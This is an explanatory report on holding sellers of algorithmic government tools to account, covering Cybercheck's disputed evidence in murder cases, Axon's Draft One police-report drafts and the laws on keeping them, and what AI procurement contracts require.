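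CMS has said it may also track whether refusals lead to more surgery, new prescriptions for pain medication, emergency visits or deaths. If these became more common among people refused back injections than among similar patients in other states, that would suggest many of those refused had needed the treatment.

If the audits found many wrong refusals, CMS could charge for each one instead of reducing the company's total payment. In the example, with 20% overturned, the company gains about $700 on average from each wrong refusal. If auditors checked one refusal in ten, a charge of about $7,000 for each wrong one they found would cancel the gain.

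## Cybercheck: what happens when prosecutors withdraw the evidence

A WISeR company loses its fee when an appeal overturns a refusal. For a company that sells evidence to the police, the risk is that no jury will hear the evidence, which would then lose much of its value. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold American police Cybercheck, a tool it said could place suspects at crime scenes. By October 2024 prosecutors had withdrawn Cybercheck reports in five murder cases, and judges in Ohio and New York had excluded them in others.

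### What the company claimed

A detective enters basic details of a case into Cybercheck, and the software does the rest without human help, according to its founder, Adam Mosher. He has testified that more than 700 algorithms search public web data and build a "cyber profile" of the suspect from email addresses, phone numbers and online accounts. Phones constantly try to connect to nearby wireless devices such as routers and printers. Cybercheck supposedly finds traces of these attempts and uses the locations of the routers and printers to work out where the person was, even years earlier.

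The service was cheap. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) gives a price as low as $309 a case. Akron, Ohio, agreed to pay $25,000 for 50 cases and 40 hours of "real time intelligence", according to an NBC News report reposted in the AI Incident Database.

Each report gave an accuracy figure, such as 93.13% or 98.2%. At a murder trial in November 2022, Mosher testified that Cybercheck had run about 2,900 location searches since January 2021 and that only one person had turned out to be somewhere else. That record is hard to reconcile with the percentages in the reports. If 98.2% were the chance that a report is right, 2,900 searches would produce about 52 wrong locations, and at 93.13% they would produce about 200. The percentages may measure something else, but Mosher has testified that Cybercheck does not record exactly how it calculates them. About 1,900 of the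 searches were for past locations, which police often cannot check, so the one known error is weak evidence of how many there were.

Mosher testified in two Akron cases that nobody had peer-reviewed the software. In a third, he said that the University of Saskatchewan had reviewed it. The judge ordered him to produce the study, and he sent a 47-page document that appeared to be a set of instructions and named no reviewer. The university told NBC News that it had held a research contract with the company but had no part in the document, and that nobody had peer-reviewed the research.

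Rob Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company whose courses Mosher had taken, told Wired that finding out whether a phone has contacted a particular network requires intercepting the signal or getting into the device or the network's logs. None of these is public. Global Intelligence replied that outside analysts reproduce its findings by hand, but did not address Lee's objection.

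### A report for the wrong day

On 2 August 2020, gunmen in Akron shot at a parked car and killed a 20-month-old boy. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza, but neither his phone company's records nor Google's put him at the scene. Two years later Cybercheck put him there, with a stated accuracy of 93.13%.

Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report covered 20 August. A police employee had apparently typed the wrong date. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the right date and everything else unchanged, including the time of day, the two wireless devices and the accuracy figure. Both reports could be true only if Mendoza's phone had contacted the same devices at the same time of day, 18 days apart. The company stood by both reports and told Wired that such repetition was not uncommon.

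The typing mistake was a much better test of the product than the company had offered. Police could have run such tests on purpose, for a few hundred dollars each, by asking Cybercheck to locate a suspect on several random dates, or a detective on a night when his whereabouts were on record. They would have needed neither the source code nor an expert. The emails and interviews that Wired examined show little sign that agencies asked for any evidence before buying.

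### What the defence asked for

Defence lawyers in Akron requested the software, its algorithms, the data behind each report and a list of cases in which Mosher had testified. Much of the data no longer existed, because Cybercheck keeps only what it classes as relevant and puts in the report. Mosher said storing everything it searches would take zettabytes, but the company needed to store only the records that linked a suspect to a device. In one Akron robbery case, Cybercheck had searched 1.1 petabytes, about a millionth of a zettabyte.

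Mosher also argued that a skilled investigator with the report could find the same information online. In the robbery case, the defence's experts could not find the social media accounts the report cited. The report also attributed one email address to both defendants without showing how the software had verified it.

Mosher refused to hand over the code. In September 2023 he told a judge that he had offered another defendant's experts several days with him to see how the technology worked, but that he would not "blindly send" the material, even under a protective order. Malarcik says that experts in one case saw only a couple of hundred lines of code, which did roughly what a Google search does, although Mosher had testified that there were a million lines. The company did not respond to that claim.

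Ohio prosecutors must give the defence material that they possess or that is "reasonably available" to them. They did not have the code, and in 2023 two Akron-area judges excluded the reports because the state had failed to produce it. The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed one of those orders in *State v. Carr* (2024) because the judge had given prosecutors 48 hours to produce the code and then imposed the harshest sanction, when he could have postponed the trial. Nobody had subpoenaed Mosher, and the defence had filed its motions two weeks before trial without asking for a Daubert hearing. A week later, in *State v. Rankin* (2024), the court reversed the other order because the judge had tried to reproduce Cybercheck's results himself on Google.

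Neither decision endorsed Cybercheck. In *Carr* the court acknowledged an argument that the code was reasonably available to the state, since the product is sold only to law enforcement to help investigate crimes, but it did not decide the question. Minnesota's drivers did not face that uncertainty, because the state had claimed ownership of the breath-test code when it invited bids.

### Who withdrew, and when

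| Defendant | What happened to the Cybercheck evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Salah Mahdi, Ohio | The jury heard it | Convicted; upheld December 2023 |
| Adarus Black, Ohio | The jury heard it | Convicted; upheld March 2024 |
| Javion Rankin, Ohio | Judge excluded it; reversed September 2024 | Returned to the trial judge |
| Demonte and Demetrius Carr, Ohio | Judge excluded it; reversed September 2024 | Returned to the trial judge |
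| Sergio Cerna, Texas | Prosecutor withdrew it during a Daubert hearing, January 2024 | Convicted; life sentence |
| Phillip Mendoza, Ohio | Prosecutors withdrew it two days before a Daubert hearing | Pleaded guilty; at least 15 years |

In Cerna's case, Cybercheck had reported, with a stated accuracy of 97.25%, that his profile contacted a wireless printer near where deputies found a woman's burned body. By the hearing, nobody could find the printer. The prosecutor, Lisa Borden, withdrew the evidence before the defence could cross-examine Mosher, and won a conviction without it. Wired found no other Daubert hearing on Cybercheck, so as of October 2024 no court had completed one.

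Withdrawing the report makes sense for a prosecutor with other evidence, and it spares the company a ruling that defendants elsewhere could cite. Prosecutors fought harder where they needed the report. In *Carr*, they planned to use it to show that the brothers had been near the victim when he died. In Rankin's case, they told the appeals court that losing the report had "destroyed" any chance of an effective prosecution, though Ohio's rules call for such a statement in these appeals. Rankin left jail during the appeal.

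The two juries that heard Cybercheck evidence did so because the defense had not challenged it. Mahdi's lawyer never asked for a Daubert hearing, and Black's lawyers did not object to Mosher's testimony at trial. The Ohio Court of Appeals then had to consider only whether the evidence had changed the result. In *State v. Mahdi* (2023), it pointed to phone records, a witness who had picked out Mahdi's photograph, and a shell casing carrying his mother's DNA. In *State v. Black* (2024), it assumed "without deciding" that Mosher's testimony was improper, and upheld the conviction because of other evidence, including video of the car used in the shooting. In both cases, as with Eric Loomis's risk score, the court did not need to decide whether the software worked because there were other grounds for the result.

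In 2023 a New York judge did rule on reliability, barring Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, according to NBC News. Under the more lenient reading of *Daubert* in *Anderson*, prosecutors would mainly have to show that someone could test the tool objectively. Cybercheck could be tested on people whose movements are known, but without records a defendant still could not check the report about him.

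### Mosher's testimony

Mosher's claims about his past testimony were another problem for the company. Prosecutors in Boulder County, Colorado, planned to call him in a case about child sexual abuse images, and he told the court that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. The defence lawyer, Eric Zale, hired investigators, who learned from the Canadian authorities that in one case the defendant had pleaded guilty on the first day and Mosher had never testified, and that in the other nobody had been charged. The Boulder prosecutors moved to dismiss their case in August 2023 without giving a reason in the filing.

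Global Intelligence did not dispute that Mosher had made the statement. It told Wired that he thought he had to report all his involvement with courts, including written statements, and that other prosecutors had attributed the matter to something "lost in translation". An Akron prosecutor had used nearly the same words in September 2023, when he said his office would not investigate. In October 2024 the sheriff of Summit County, which includes Akron, confirmed an investigation into whether Mosher had lied under oath.

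### What exclusion cost the company

Police paid for Cybercheck in advance, so Global Intelligence kept its fee even if a court excluded a report, but it risked losing the next contract. The challenges in Summit County do seem to have lost the company business. Prosecutors there had used or planned to use Cybercheck in ten cases and withdrew it from four, and Wired reported that the company's work in Ohio had faded away. But the prosecutors were already asking other companies whether they could offer the same kind of search.

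Other customers gave different reasons for dropping Cybercheck. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation signed a $30,000 trial contract and submitted more than a dozen cases, but got no results in many of them. An email provider also told the bureau that an address in one report had never existed. The bureau decided not to buy again. The sheriff's office in Yakima County, Washington, paid $11,000 for 20 cases, then stopped using the tool. Its spokesman had heard this was because little of the information was accurate. A Mississippi analyst looking for a missing child called the suspects Cybercheck supplied "completely false" and a waste of her time.

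The errors had hurt these agencies directly. When Cybercheck identifies someone new, detectives have to follow up the lead, and a wrong one wastes days of their time. A report that places an existing suspect at the scene doesn't create this work, and an error in it can look like a breakthrough. Police already suspected Mendoza, Cerna and Black when they requested the reports on them. Courts matter most in cases like these, because the buyer has the least reason to doubt the result.

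Police in Aurora, Colorado, called Cybercheck beneficial in two of five cases, although neither had led to an arrest. One report correctly placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, but the Illinois police department that bought it could not get a search warrant because the report came with no supporting evidence. Keeping records would have made the product more useful to police and fairer to defendants.

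### The proposed federal rule

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft of a new Federal Rule of Evidence, Rule 707, for public comment. When a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the judge would have to apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony in Rule 702, the rule behind the Daubert hearing. The draft exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. Comments closed in February 2026, and under the judiciary's usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

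The proposed federal rule would close a gap that lets a detective present a printout nobody in the courtroom can explain. One objection is that it might encourage lawyers to do without the expert, leaving the defence with nobody to cross-examine. The rule would have changed little for Cybercheck, because state courts do not have to follow the federal rules. Mosher also testified, so the ordinary rules for experts already applied, and Mahdi and Black needed a lawyer who would object under them.

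### Cases that never reach a hearing

Challenging Cybercheck took private investigators in Colorado and forensic experts in Ohio, and Malarcik handled several of the Akron cases himself. Few defendants have that kind of help. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, and a defendant considering a plea offer has to guess how a jury would react to a report with a claimed accuracy of 98.2%. If he pleads guilty, no judge examines the report.

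Most of Cybercheck's output never got that far. Mosher testified that agencies had run about 24,000 searches since 2017. Wired found 13 cases in which prosecutors intended to use a report at trial. Even if the true number were ten times higher, that would be about one case for every 185 searches.

A report can also do harm before a court rejects it. New York State Police arrested Edward Holley in 2023 for the 2003 murder of his former girlfriend, Megan McDonald, and cited Cybercheck in the criminal complaint. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) describes messages showing that an investigator and Cybercheck's founder knew local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. The special prosecutor who took over the case said in June 2024 that she had not relied on it.

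Police had suspected Holley for years, partly because of what prosecutors called conflicting statements, so they might have arrested him anyway. A grand jury indicted him in January 2024. Cybergenetics' *New York v Edward Holley* reports that one of its staff presented TrueAllele results to the grand jury and at both of his trials, and that the judge had admitted them without a hearing. The first jury could not agree. The second acquitted him on 18 March 2026, after he had spent more than two years in jail. Gomez (2026), in *Edward Holley speaks out after acquittal in Megan McDonald murder retrial*, reports that the Cybercheck evidence had been ruled out as unreliable.

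## Axon's Draft One: police reports whose first draft is not kept

Axon Enterprise, which makes Tasers and dominates the American market for police body cameras, sells Draft One, which writes the first draft of an officer's report. Police began using it in 2024, and it runs on a version of the model behind ChatGPT. Axon chose not to keep these drafts, and it did not have the excuse Cybercheck's founder gave, that storing everything his software searched would be impossible, because each draft is only a few hundred words long.

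A police report is often the only official account of an incident. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) lists decisions that depend on the report, including whether there was probable cause for an arrest, whether to detain someone before trial and what plea bargain to offer.

### From recording to signature

When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and a program transcribes it. About five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the steps:

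1. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest.
2. The program suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, and the officer can type or dictate them.
3. The model writes between about 200 and 800 words. It works from what people said, not from the video, and leaves bracketed gaps for missing information.
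4. The officer fills the gaps, corrects mistakes and types his name under a statement that he has reviewed the report and is willing to testify to its accuracy.
5. He pastes the text into the department's records system or, if the department uses Axon's own, submits it to a supervisor.

The accuracy of the report depends on the officer reading the draft carefully. Axon offers settings to encourage this, and each police department decides which to use. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. Another requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%, but an officer can meet it by moving words around without catching any errors. By default, Draft One does not write reports on felonies or arrests, but a department can lift this restriction.

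At launch, the department kept the recording, the transcript, the final report and a log showing who had asked for a draft and signed the statement. The AI's draft and the officer's edited versions disappeared when the officer closed the browser window.

### Sparing customers "disclosure headaches"

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation based on police emails, user manuals and Axon's marketing. It found a video of a panel discussion in which someone asked an Axon product manager whether anyone could later see which parts of a report the AI had suggested. He replied that Axon did not store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Prosecutors must give the defence evidence that could help it, but they cannot hand over a draft that was not kept.

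Suppose a suspect says "yeah" while an officer is talking, only to show that he is listening, and the report states that he admitted hitting someone. The recording can reveal the error, but the first draft is needed to tell whether the AI or the officer introduced it. If the admission was in the draft, the AI misinterpreted the "yeah" and the officer missed the mistake. If it wasn't, the officer added it, which would damage his credibility with a jury much more. Without the draft, he can blame the AI and nobody can prove otherwise.

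Axon responded that Draft One mirrors existing police practice, in which departments save only the final version of a report, according to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. Another Axon executive said that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to keep every draft. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a draft typed by a single author, combines the work of the officer and Axon.

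EFF has the stronger argument, though Axon can fairly point out that the recording, which is the best evidence of what people said, survives. The greater loss is that a department can't compare thousands of drafts with the recordings and final reports to learn how often the AI makes mistakes and how often officers correct them. Without the drafts, an AI error that gets into a report looks like the officer's own, so Axon is unlikely to face consequences for it.

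Some departments could not find the reports that Draft One had helped write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the disclosure it required in each one. But when a Colorado police department struggled with a journalist's request, an Axon representative explained that the company tracked these reports internally and exported the data.

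### A prosecutor's office refuses

The product manager had prosecutors' convenience in mind, but one office saw the missing draft as a reason to reject the reports altogether. On 25 September 2024 Daniel Clark, a chief deputy in the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office in Seattle, told local police that the office would not accept any narrative produced with AI. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes it as the first prosecutor's office in the country to announce such a policy publicly, and criticizes the lack of published test results for the tool.

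In the memo, which GeekWire printed in full, Clark ruled out public chatbots because they could expose confidential police information. He objected to Draft One because it kept neither its draft nor a record of the officer's corrections, decided by itself which audio was unintelligible, and did not track its error rate. He had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. Techdirt has mocked a Utah report in which AI turned an officer into a frog, a mistake any reader would notice. Clark was worried about small mistakes that a tired officer would miss and then certify under penalty of perjury. If the officer later said in court that the AI had made the mistake, there would be no draft to back him up, and he could be left with a record of dishonesty.

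Other prosecutors have asked for less. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested that reports disclose the use of Draft One. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI to write reports, and that the Wayne County prosecutor had urged caution.

### Does it save time?

Police buy Draft One mainly to reduce paperwork. Axon advertised that Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82% in Fort Collins, Colorado. Ian Adams, a researcher and former police officer, thought the figure flimsy because it came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. According to KQED, a report in the same department took 23 minutes without Draft One and eight with it, a cut of 65%.

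*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the first independent test, a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Adams had expected the tool to save time, but officers who used it wrote their reports no faster. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion after a three-month trial and did not keep the product. Their deputy chief said that checking the drafts took up some of the time saved by generating them (EFF).

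The Manchester trial covered one department and an early version of Draft One. AI models have improved a great deal since, and better drafts should need fewer corrections. But officers still have to check each draft against what they remember, and a faster model does little to shorten that check.

Officers' impressions are a poor guide to whether an AI tool saves time. In a survey after a randomised trial in one department, 48% of officers who had used the tool said it saved them time, but their views on its speed did not differ significantly from those of officers who had not used it.

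Axon has told prosecutors and reporters that its own studies found Draft One's reports to be of high quality. One study, which Axon ran with outside experts, was a double-blind comparison with reports that officers wrote alone. In a later experiment, 92 police supervisors with an average of nearly 22 years' experience approving reports graded 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. Across 354 evaluations, their overall scores showed no difference, but they rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six separate measures of quality.

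This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If AI made no difference and the six measures were independent, at least one of them would produce a result this strong about one time in five, and all six would lean the same way about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). But the measures are not independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several of them. The ACLU went too far in concluding that experienced police managers recognise AI reports as a step backwards. A more worrying finding was that supervisors approved AI-assisted and other reports at the same rate, whatever doubts they had about accuracy.

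### California and Utah

California's public defenders sponsored a bill, SB 524, to make police keep the drafts, according to a California Assembly analysis. EFF pointed out in July 2025 that Draft One, as built, could not comply. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025. Utah's disclosure requirement was already in force, although Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* called California the first state to require disclosure. The table compares California's new rules, in *Penal Code section 13663*, with Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

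| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
| Covers | Official reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation | Any police report or other police record made partly or wholly with generative AI |
| Notice to readers | Names each AI program and states that AI wrote all or part of the report | States that the report contains AI-generated content |
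| Officer's signature | Confirms that he reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | Confirms that he read and reviewed it for accuracy |
| First draft | The agency keeps it as long as the report | No requirement |
| Log | Shows who used AI and which recordings | No requirement |
| Seller's use of police data | Only for the agency's purposes, under a court order, or to fix and improve the system | No rule |

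California's rule also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. This makes it harder for a defence lawyer to treat the AI's wording as something the officer once said and later contradicted. The protection is sensible because officers might otherwise hesitate to correct a draft heavily. The rule sets no penalty for an agency that loses a draft, so a defendant would have to ask a judge for a remedy.

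A defendant learns from Utah's notice that AI was involved but gets nothing to compare with the report. A second Utah bill would have made each agency state which safeguard settings it requires, which it leaves off and which its staff can bypass. The state Senate passed it 28 to 0 in February 2026, but the House returned it in March and it did not become law (FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026)).

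### What Axon changed

California's law places duties on police agencies, not on Axon, but an agency cannot lawfully use a product that destroys drafts the agency must keep. Axon therefore had to change Draft One or lose its Californian customers. It announced in its guide that a feature due in December 2025, a month before the law took effect, would store the original draft and let administrators download it. It said the feature supports new legislation requiring agencies to keep these drafts.

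Axon offers the setting that stores drafts to police across the United States, not only in California. It does not offer the setting in other countries, including Canada, where it also supports Draft One. The setting is off by default. Axon says agencies need to update their policies before they start storing drafts. That is a reasonable concern for a few months, but the default also means that a department stores no drafts until someone turns the setting on. A department outside California that does so creates a document that defence lawyers can request, a problem Axon had promised to spare it. It therefore has little reason to turn the setting on unless prosecutors, a court or a purchase contract require the drafts.

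Axon stores the AI's original text but not the officer's edited versions or the notes he typed or dictated beforehand. The log shows whether he dictated anything, but not what he said. If the draft contains a detail that isn't in the recording, the stored files don't show whether it came from the officer's notes or the AI made it up. A department can also generate a report from notes alone, with no recording to check it against. California requires agencies to keep the first draft, but not the notes that went into it.

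A second setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the recording it was based on. Axon warns departments not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than recordings, and a California department that ignored the warning could break the law. The 2026 guide also describes a department-wide usage report for Draft One, which EFF had not found in the documentation it reviewed in 2025.

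### Arizona: disclosure without a draft

Two cases in Maricopa County, Arizona, in November 2026 showed what can happen when a court learns that AI helped write a report but not how much. In one, a state trooper arrested a man for allegedly driving drunk at 100 miles an hour, and ended his report with a note that he had used Truleo, a rival to Draft One. Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the county's Superior Court, said he could not meaningfully weigh whether AI had written the allegations. He found no probable cause at that stage and released the man, though the case could continue, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

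The other report came from police in the suburb of Gilbert, who had used Draft One after arresting a woman in a domestic dispute. Fenzel rejected the felony charge because the facts in the report did not support it. He found probable cause for the lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about what the AI had contributed. Axon's default settings would have blocked a draft for a felony or an arrest, so either the department had changed them or the officer had not entered the incident as either one.

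The county attorney's office responded to the courts' concerns by suggesting a disclosure for officers to use, as The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports. In it, the officer states that he used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from his own investigation. This would be misleading from an officer who used Draft One, which composes the account of events from a transcript before he has written a word, though it may be true of one who asks a chatbot to tidy his prose. Fenzel wanted to know how much of the report was the AI's work, and he could have judged that by comparing it with the first draft. Since December 2025, Gilbert's police had been able to save such drafts by switching on a setting.

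## Contract clauses: what model terms ask for and what agencies sign

A police department that buys Draft One could require Axon in the contract to store every first draft. An agency has the most influence over a seller before it signs, and several governments have published contract terms for agencies to use then. But the contracts agencies actually sign consist mostly of standard commercial language.

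The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a schedule that public bodies may choose to attach to their contracts. High-risk AI is the category that the EU's AI Act regulates most strictly, and it includes many systems for policing and public benefits. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires most federal departments to secure certain rights when they buy software that makes or supports decisions about people. The main American document is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo known as M-25-22 in which the White House budget office (OMB) tells federal agencies what their AI contracts must cover.

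American states and cities can add the GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement to their ordinary contracts if they can persuade the seller to sign it. The coalition's drafting group wanted it to "give agencies more teeth on AI-specific issues" and listed auditing among the agreement's subjects.

| Term | EU clauses (2025) | Canada's directive (2023 version) | US memo M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
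| Audit | Once a year and after any substantial change; outside auditors allowed | For a specific audit or investigation; outside reviewers allowed | Regular testing, for example every quarter, on the agency's own data |
| Code and logs for courts | Seller keeps logs until the contract ends; source code only under an optional clause | Department holds every released version and may test it for a court case | No specific term |
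| Trade secrets | Optional permission to share what affected people need | No waiver; safeguards against unauthorised disclosure | No waiver; agencies may share test results internally |
| Accuracy | "Appropriate", with the required level left blank | Testing for bias and monitoring of results; no set level | Agency tests before and after purchase; no set level |
| Updates | New documents and a new self-assessment after a substantial change | Department receives each version and updates its impact assessment | Agencies should consider requiring notice of new features |
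| Indemnity | Claims over intellectual property and data protection | None | None |
| Termination | Seller is in default if it misses the deadline for fixing defects | None | Criteria for ending use, where practicable |

### What each term would change

An audit right raises the chance of detection. Under the EU clauses, the seller must let auditors interview its staff and visit its premises, and must fix any defects by a deadline. The agency pays the auditor, and also the seller's reasonable costs unless the audit uncovers a breach, which discourages audits. In the invented example, wrong results cost the benefits agency only $40,000 a year, so an agency looking only at its own budget would not pay more than that for an audit.

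The American version is more practical because agencies must run their independent tests on data they have defined themselves. The data should be as close as possible to what the system handles in real use, and the seller should not have access to it, so that the seller can't tune its program to the test. An EU audit instead checks whether the seller has kept its promises, many of which concern documents about risk and quality management.

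Access for courts also makes detection more likely, and Canada has the strongest term. Under it, the department keeps every released version of the software and can have outsiders test it for a court case. Such a term would have removed obstacles that defence experts met elsewhere. Nathaniel Adams could not confirm that he had seen the version of STRmix used in the *Caneiro* case, and Minnesota's drivers had to send an expert to Kentucky to examine the electronic code. However, the Canadian directive covers administrative decisions by federal officials, so it would probably not help a defendant in an ordinary criminal trial.

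A waiver of trade-secret claims removes the seller's usual reason for refusing access, though it detects nothing by itself. The closest provision in these documents is an optional EU clause on explaining individual decisions. It requires the seller, on the agency's request, to supply whatever is needed to explain a particular result and let the affected person verify it, including the source code and data sets. The agency may pass this material on as far as necessary to inform that person. Idaho's statute on pretrial risk tools is much broader.

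Measuring accuracy against known outcomes can detect errors, and it can also penalize them if the seller loses money when it misses the target. Hart and colleagues thought contracts for weapons worked well for this reason. The EU model clauses require "an appropriate level of accuracy" but leave the figure to an annex, which contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, calls the provision "an empty shell" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. He expects that only a few highly skilled agencies could fill in such annexes well, and that those agencies would hardly need the model clauses. He expects the others to accept whatever the seller proposes.

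The Commission could not have set one error rate to suit both a DNA program and a system that allocates school places, but the annex could have specified which errors to count, who checks them and how large a sample to use.

Notice of updates helps with detection because the agency learns when to test again. The EU duties begin only with a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. The seller will usually be the first to judge whether a change qualifies, and also carries out the assessment that follows. CMI might not have considered a new rule for rejecting breath samples substantial. Canada's rule requires the seller to deliver every released version, so nobody has to judge whether a change is substantial.

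An indemnity raises the seller's cost per error only if the law lets someone recover damages from the agency. With a broad indemnity from FAST, Michigan could have tried to pass on the $20 million it paid in *Bauserman*. The EU indemnity covers claims over intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent rights", so a person wrongly accused of fraud would have to present her claim as a data protection case for the indemnity to apply. Advice to buyers in the National Law Review also focuses on intellectual property.

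A seller loses sales when an agency terminates its contract, but the threat of termination is only credible if the agency can switch to another seller. OMB's M-25-22 requires terms against "vendor lock-in", such as the right to move data and models elsewhere and clear pricing. These terms matter to the person acted upon as well as to taxpayers, because an agency that can leave cheaply has more influence over a seller whose product makes mistakes.

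None of these terms makes the agency bear the person's loss. The agency drafts or accepts the contract and has no reason to take on that loss voluntarily.

### What Washington dropped in 2025

M-25-22 replaced OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, which the Biden administration had issued in September 2024. The earlier memo's rules for systems affecting people's rights or safety had applied only since December 2024. Its rules for other AI purchases covered only contracts that agencies put out to bid from 23 March 2025, eleven days before the new memo appeared.

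The new memo left out several instructions that could have helped the people judged:

- Contracts should, as far as practicable, require the seller to report serious AI incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours, or on a timescale that suited their severity. These could include unintended outcomes that directly harmed someone's rights.
- Where appropriate, the seller had to supply the results of tests for discrimination, including by demographic group.
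- Contracts had to include any access or information that an agency needed from the seller to notify people of adverse AI decisions and handle their appeals.
- Contracts could not stop agencies from disclosing how they tested a system or what they found.

The last of these remains in a narrower form. A contract cannot prohibit an agency from "internally disclosing" test results, but it can apparently forbid the agency from showing them to a claimant, a journalist or a state considering the same product. A judge could still order disclosure, but the claimant would first have to know that the test took place.

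Agencies must still offer remedies or appeals for decisions made with high-impact AI, and stop using such systems if they do not comply, according to the National Law Review's account of a companion memo, M-25-21. M-25-22 tells agencies to make sure their contracts allow for this, but it no longer explicitly tells them to secure the seller's help. Without that help, an agency may be unable to explain a result at an appeal hearing. M-25-22 is firmer about keeping agencies' test data from the seller, because it drops the old memo's qualification "to the extent practicable".

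In 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, proposed contract terms that would require contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours, send daily updates and preserve the relevant files for 90 days, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The government could also run its own benchmark tests. But a security incident is usually something like a data leak, so a contractor would probably not have to report that its program had wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud while working as designed.

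Neither memo binds states, cities or counties, which bought most of the systems in the American disputes described so far.

### What the signed contracts contain

EPIC, the privacy group that praised Idaho's law, collected state contracts through records requests and public databases. In *Outsourced & Automated*, Fergusson (2023) defines AI as any system that automates or supports a decision, so the collection includes rule-based programs like MiDAS. He reports that sellers routinely use trade secret law and the contracts themselves to keep their systems' workings private, so some contracts make detection less likely.

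Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, analysed this collection of 621 contracts from all 50 states. The median contract was worth about $1 million, and the average length was seven years. They also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah:

| Type of provision | Share of all provisions | Approximate number per contract |
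|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | 77% | 13.5 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 0.4 |

These shares may make the contracts look emptier than they are. A contract needs only one good audit clause, and 5.3% works out to nearly one transparency provision per contract. The number of contracts that let the agency test the system matters more, but we can't tell it from these figures. Transparency provisions include reporting duties as well as audit rights, and audit clauses in government contracts often cover invoices and records rather than software. The fairness and accountability figure is more informative, because an average of about 0.4 provisions per contract means at least half of the contracts have none.

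Kim and Kesari also report that neither Michigan's contract with FAST nor its ten-year contract with Deloitte had meaningful terms on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits. They argue that such terms could have exposed MiDAS's errors before it harmed so many people. An audit that tested MiDAS against known outcomes would have found the errors, but one that checked whether it did what Michigan had ordered would not, because the agency had supplied the faulty logic trees. If FAST had stood to lose part of its fee when independent reviewers overturned more than 5% of a random sample of fraud findings, it would have had a strong reason to object to the logic trees before building them into the program.

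Some governments have begun to write contract terms specific to AI. The California Department of General Services' *GenAI Special Provisions* require sellers to track and disclose the quality of the data they used to train generative AI. This requirement adds to the audit clause in the state's general terms. The disclosures would give California more information about a seller's methods than about how often its product is wrong.

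### Purchases that skip the negotiation

Model clauses are written on the assumption that someone will negotiate the contract. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines how cities actually buy AI, using interviews with 18 employees responsible for these purchases in seven American cities. The sample is small and the cities are anonymous, so the study cannot show how common each practice is, but it is good evidence of what goes wrong.

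Many AI products never went through competitive bidding, in which a city publishes its requirements, scores the proposals and negotiates a contract with the winner. Some cost too little to require it. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes staff buying low-cost tools with government purchasing cards. Other tools came from university partnerships or were free to anyone, like ChatGPT. Sellers also added AI features to products that cities already had under contract, without telling city staff.

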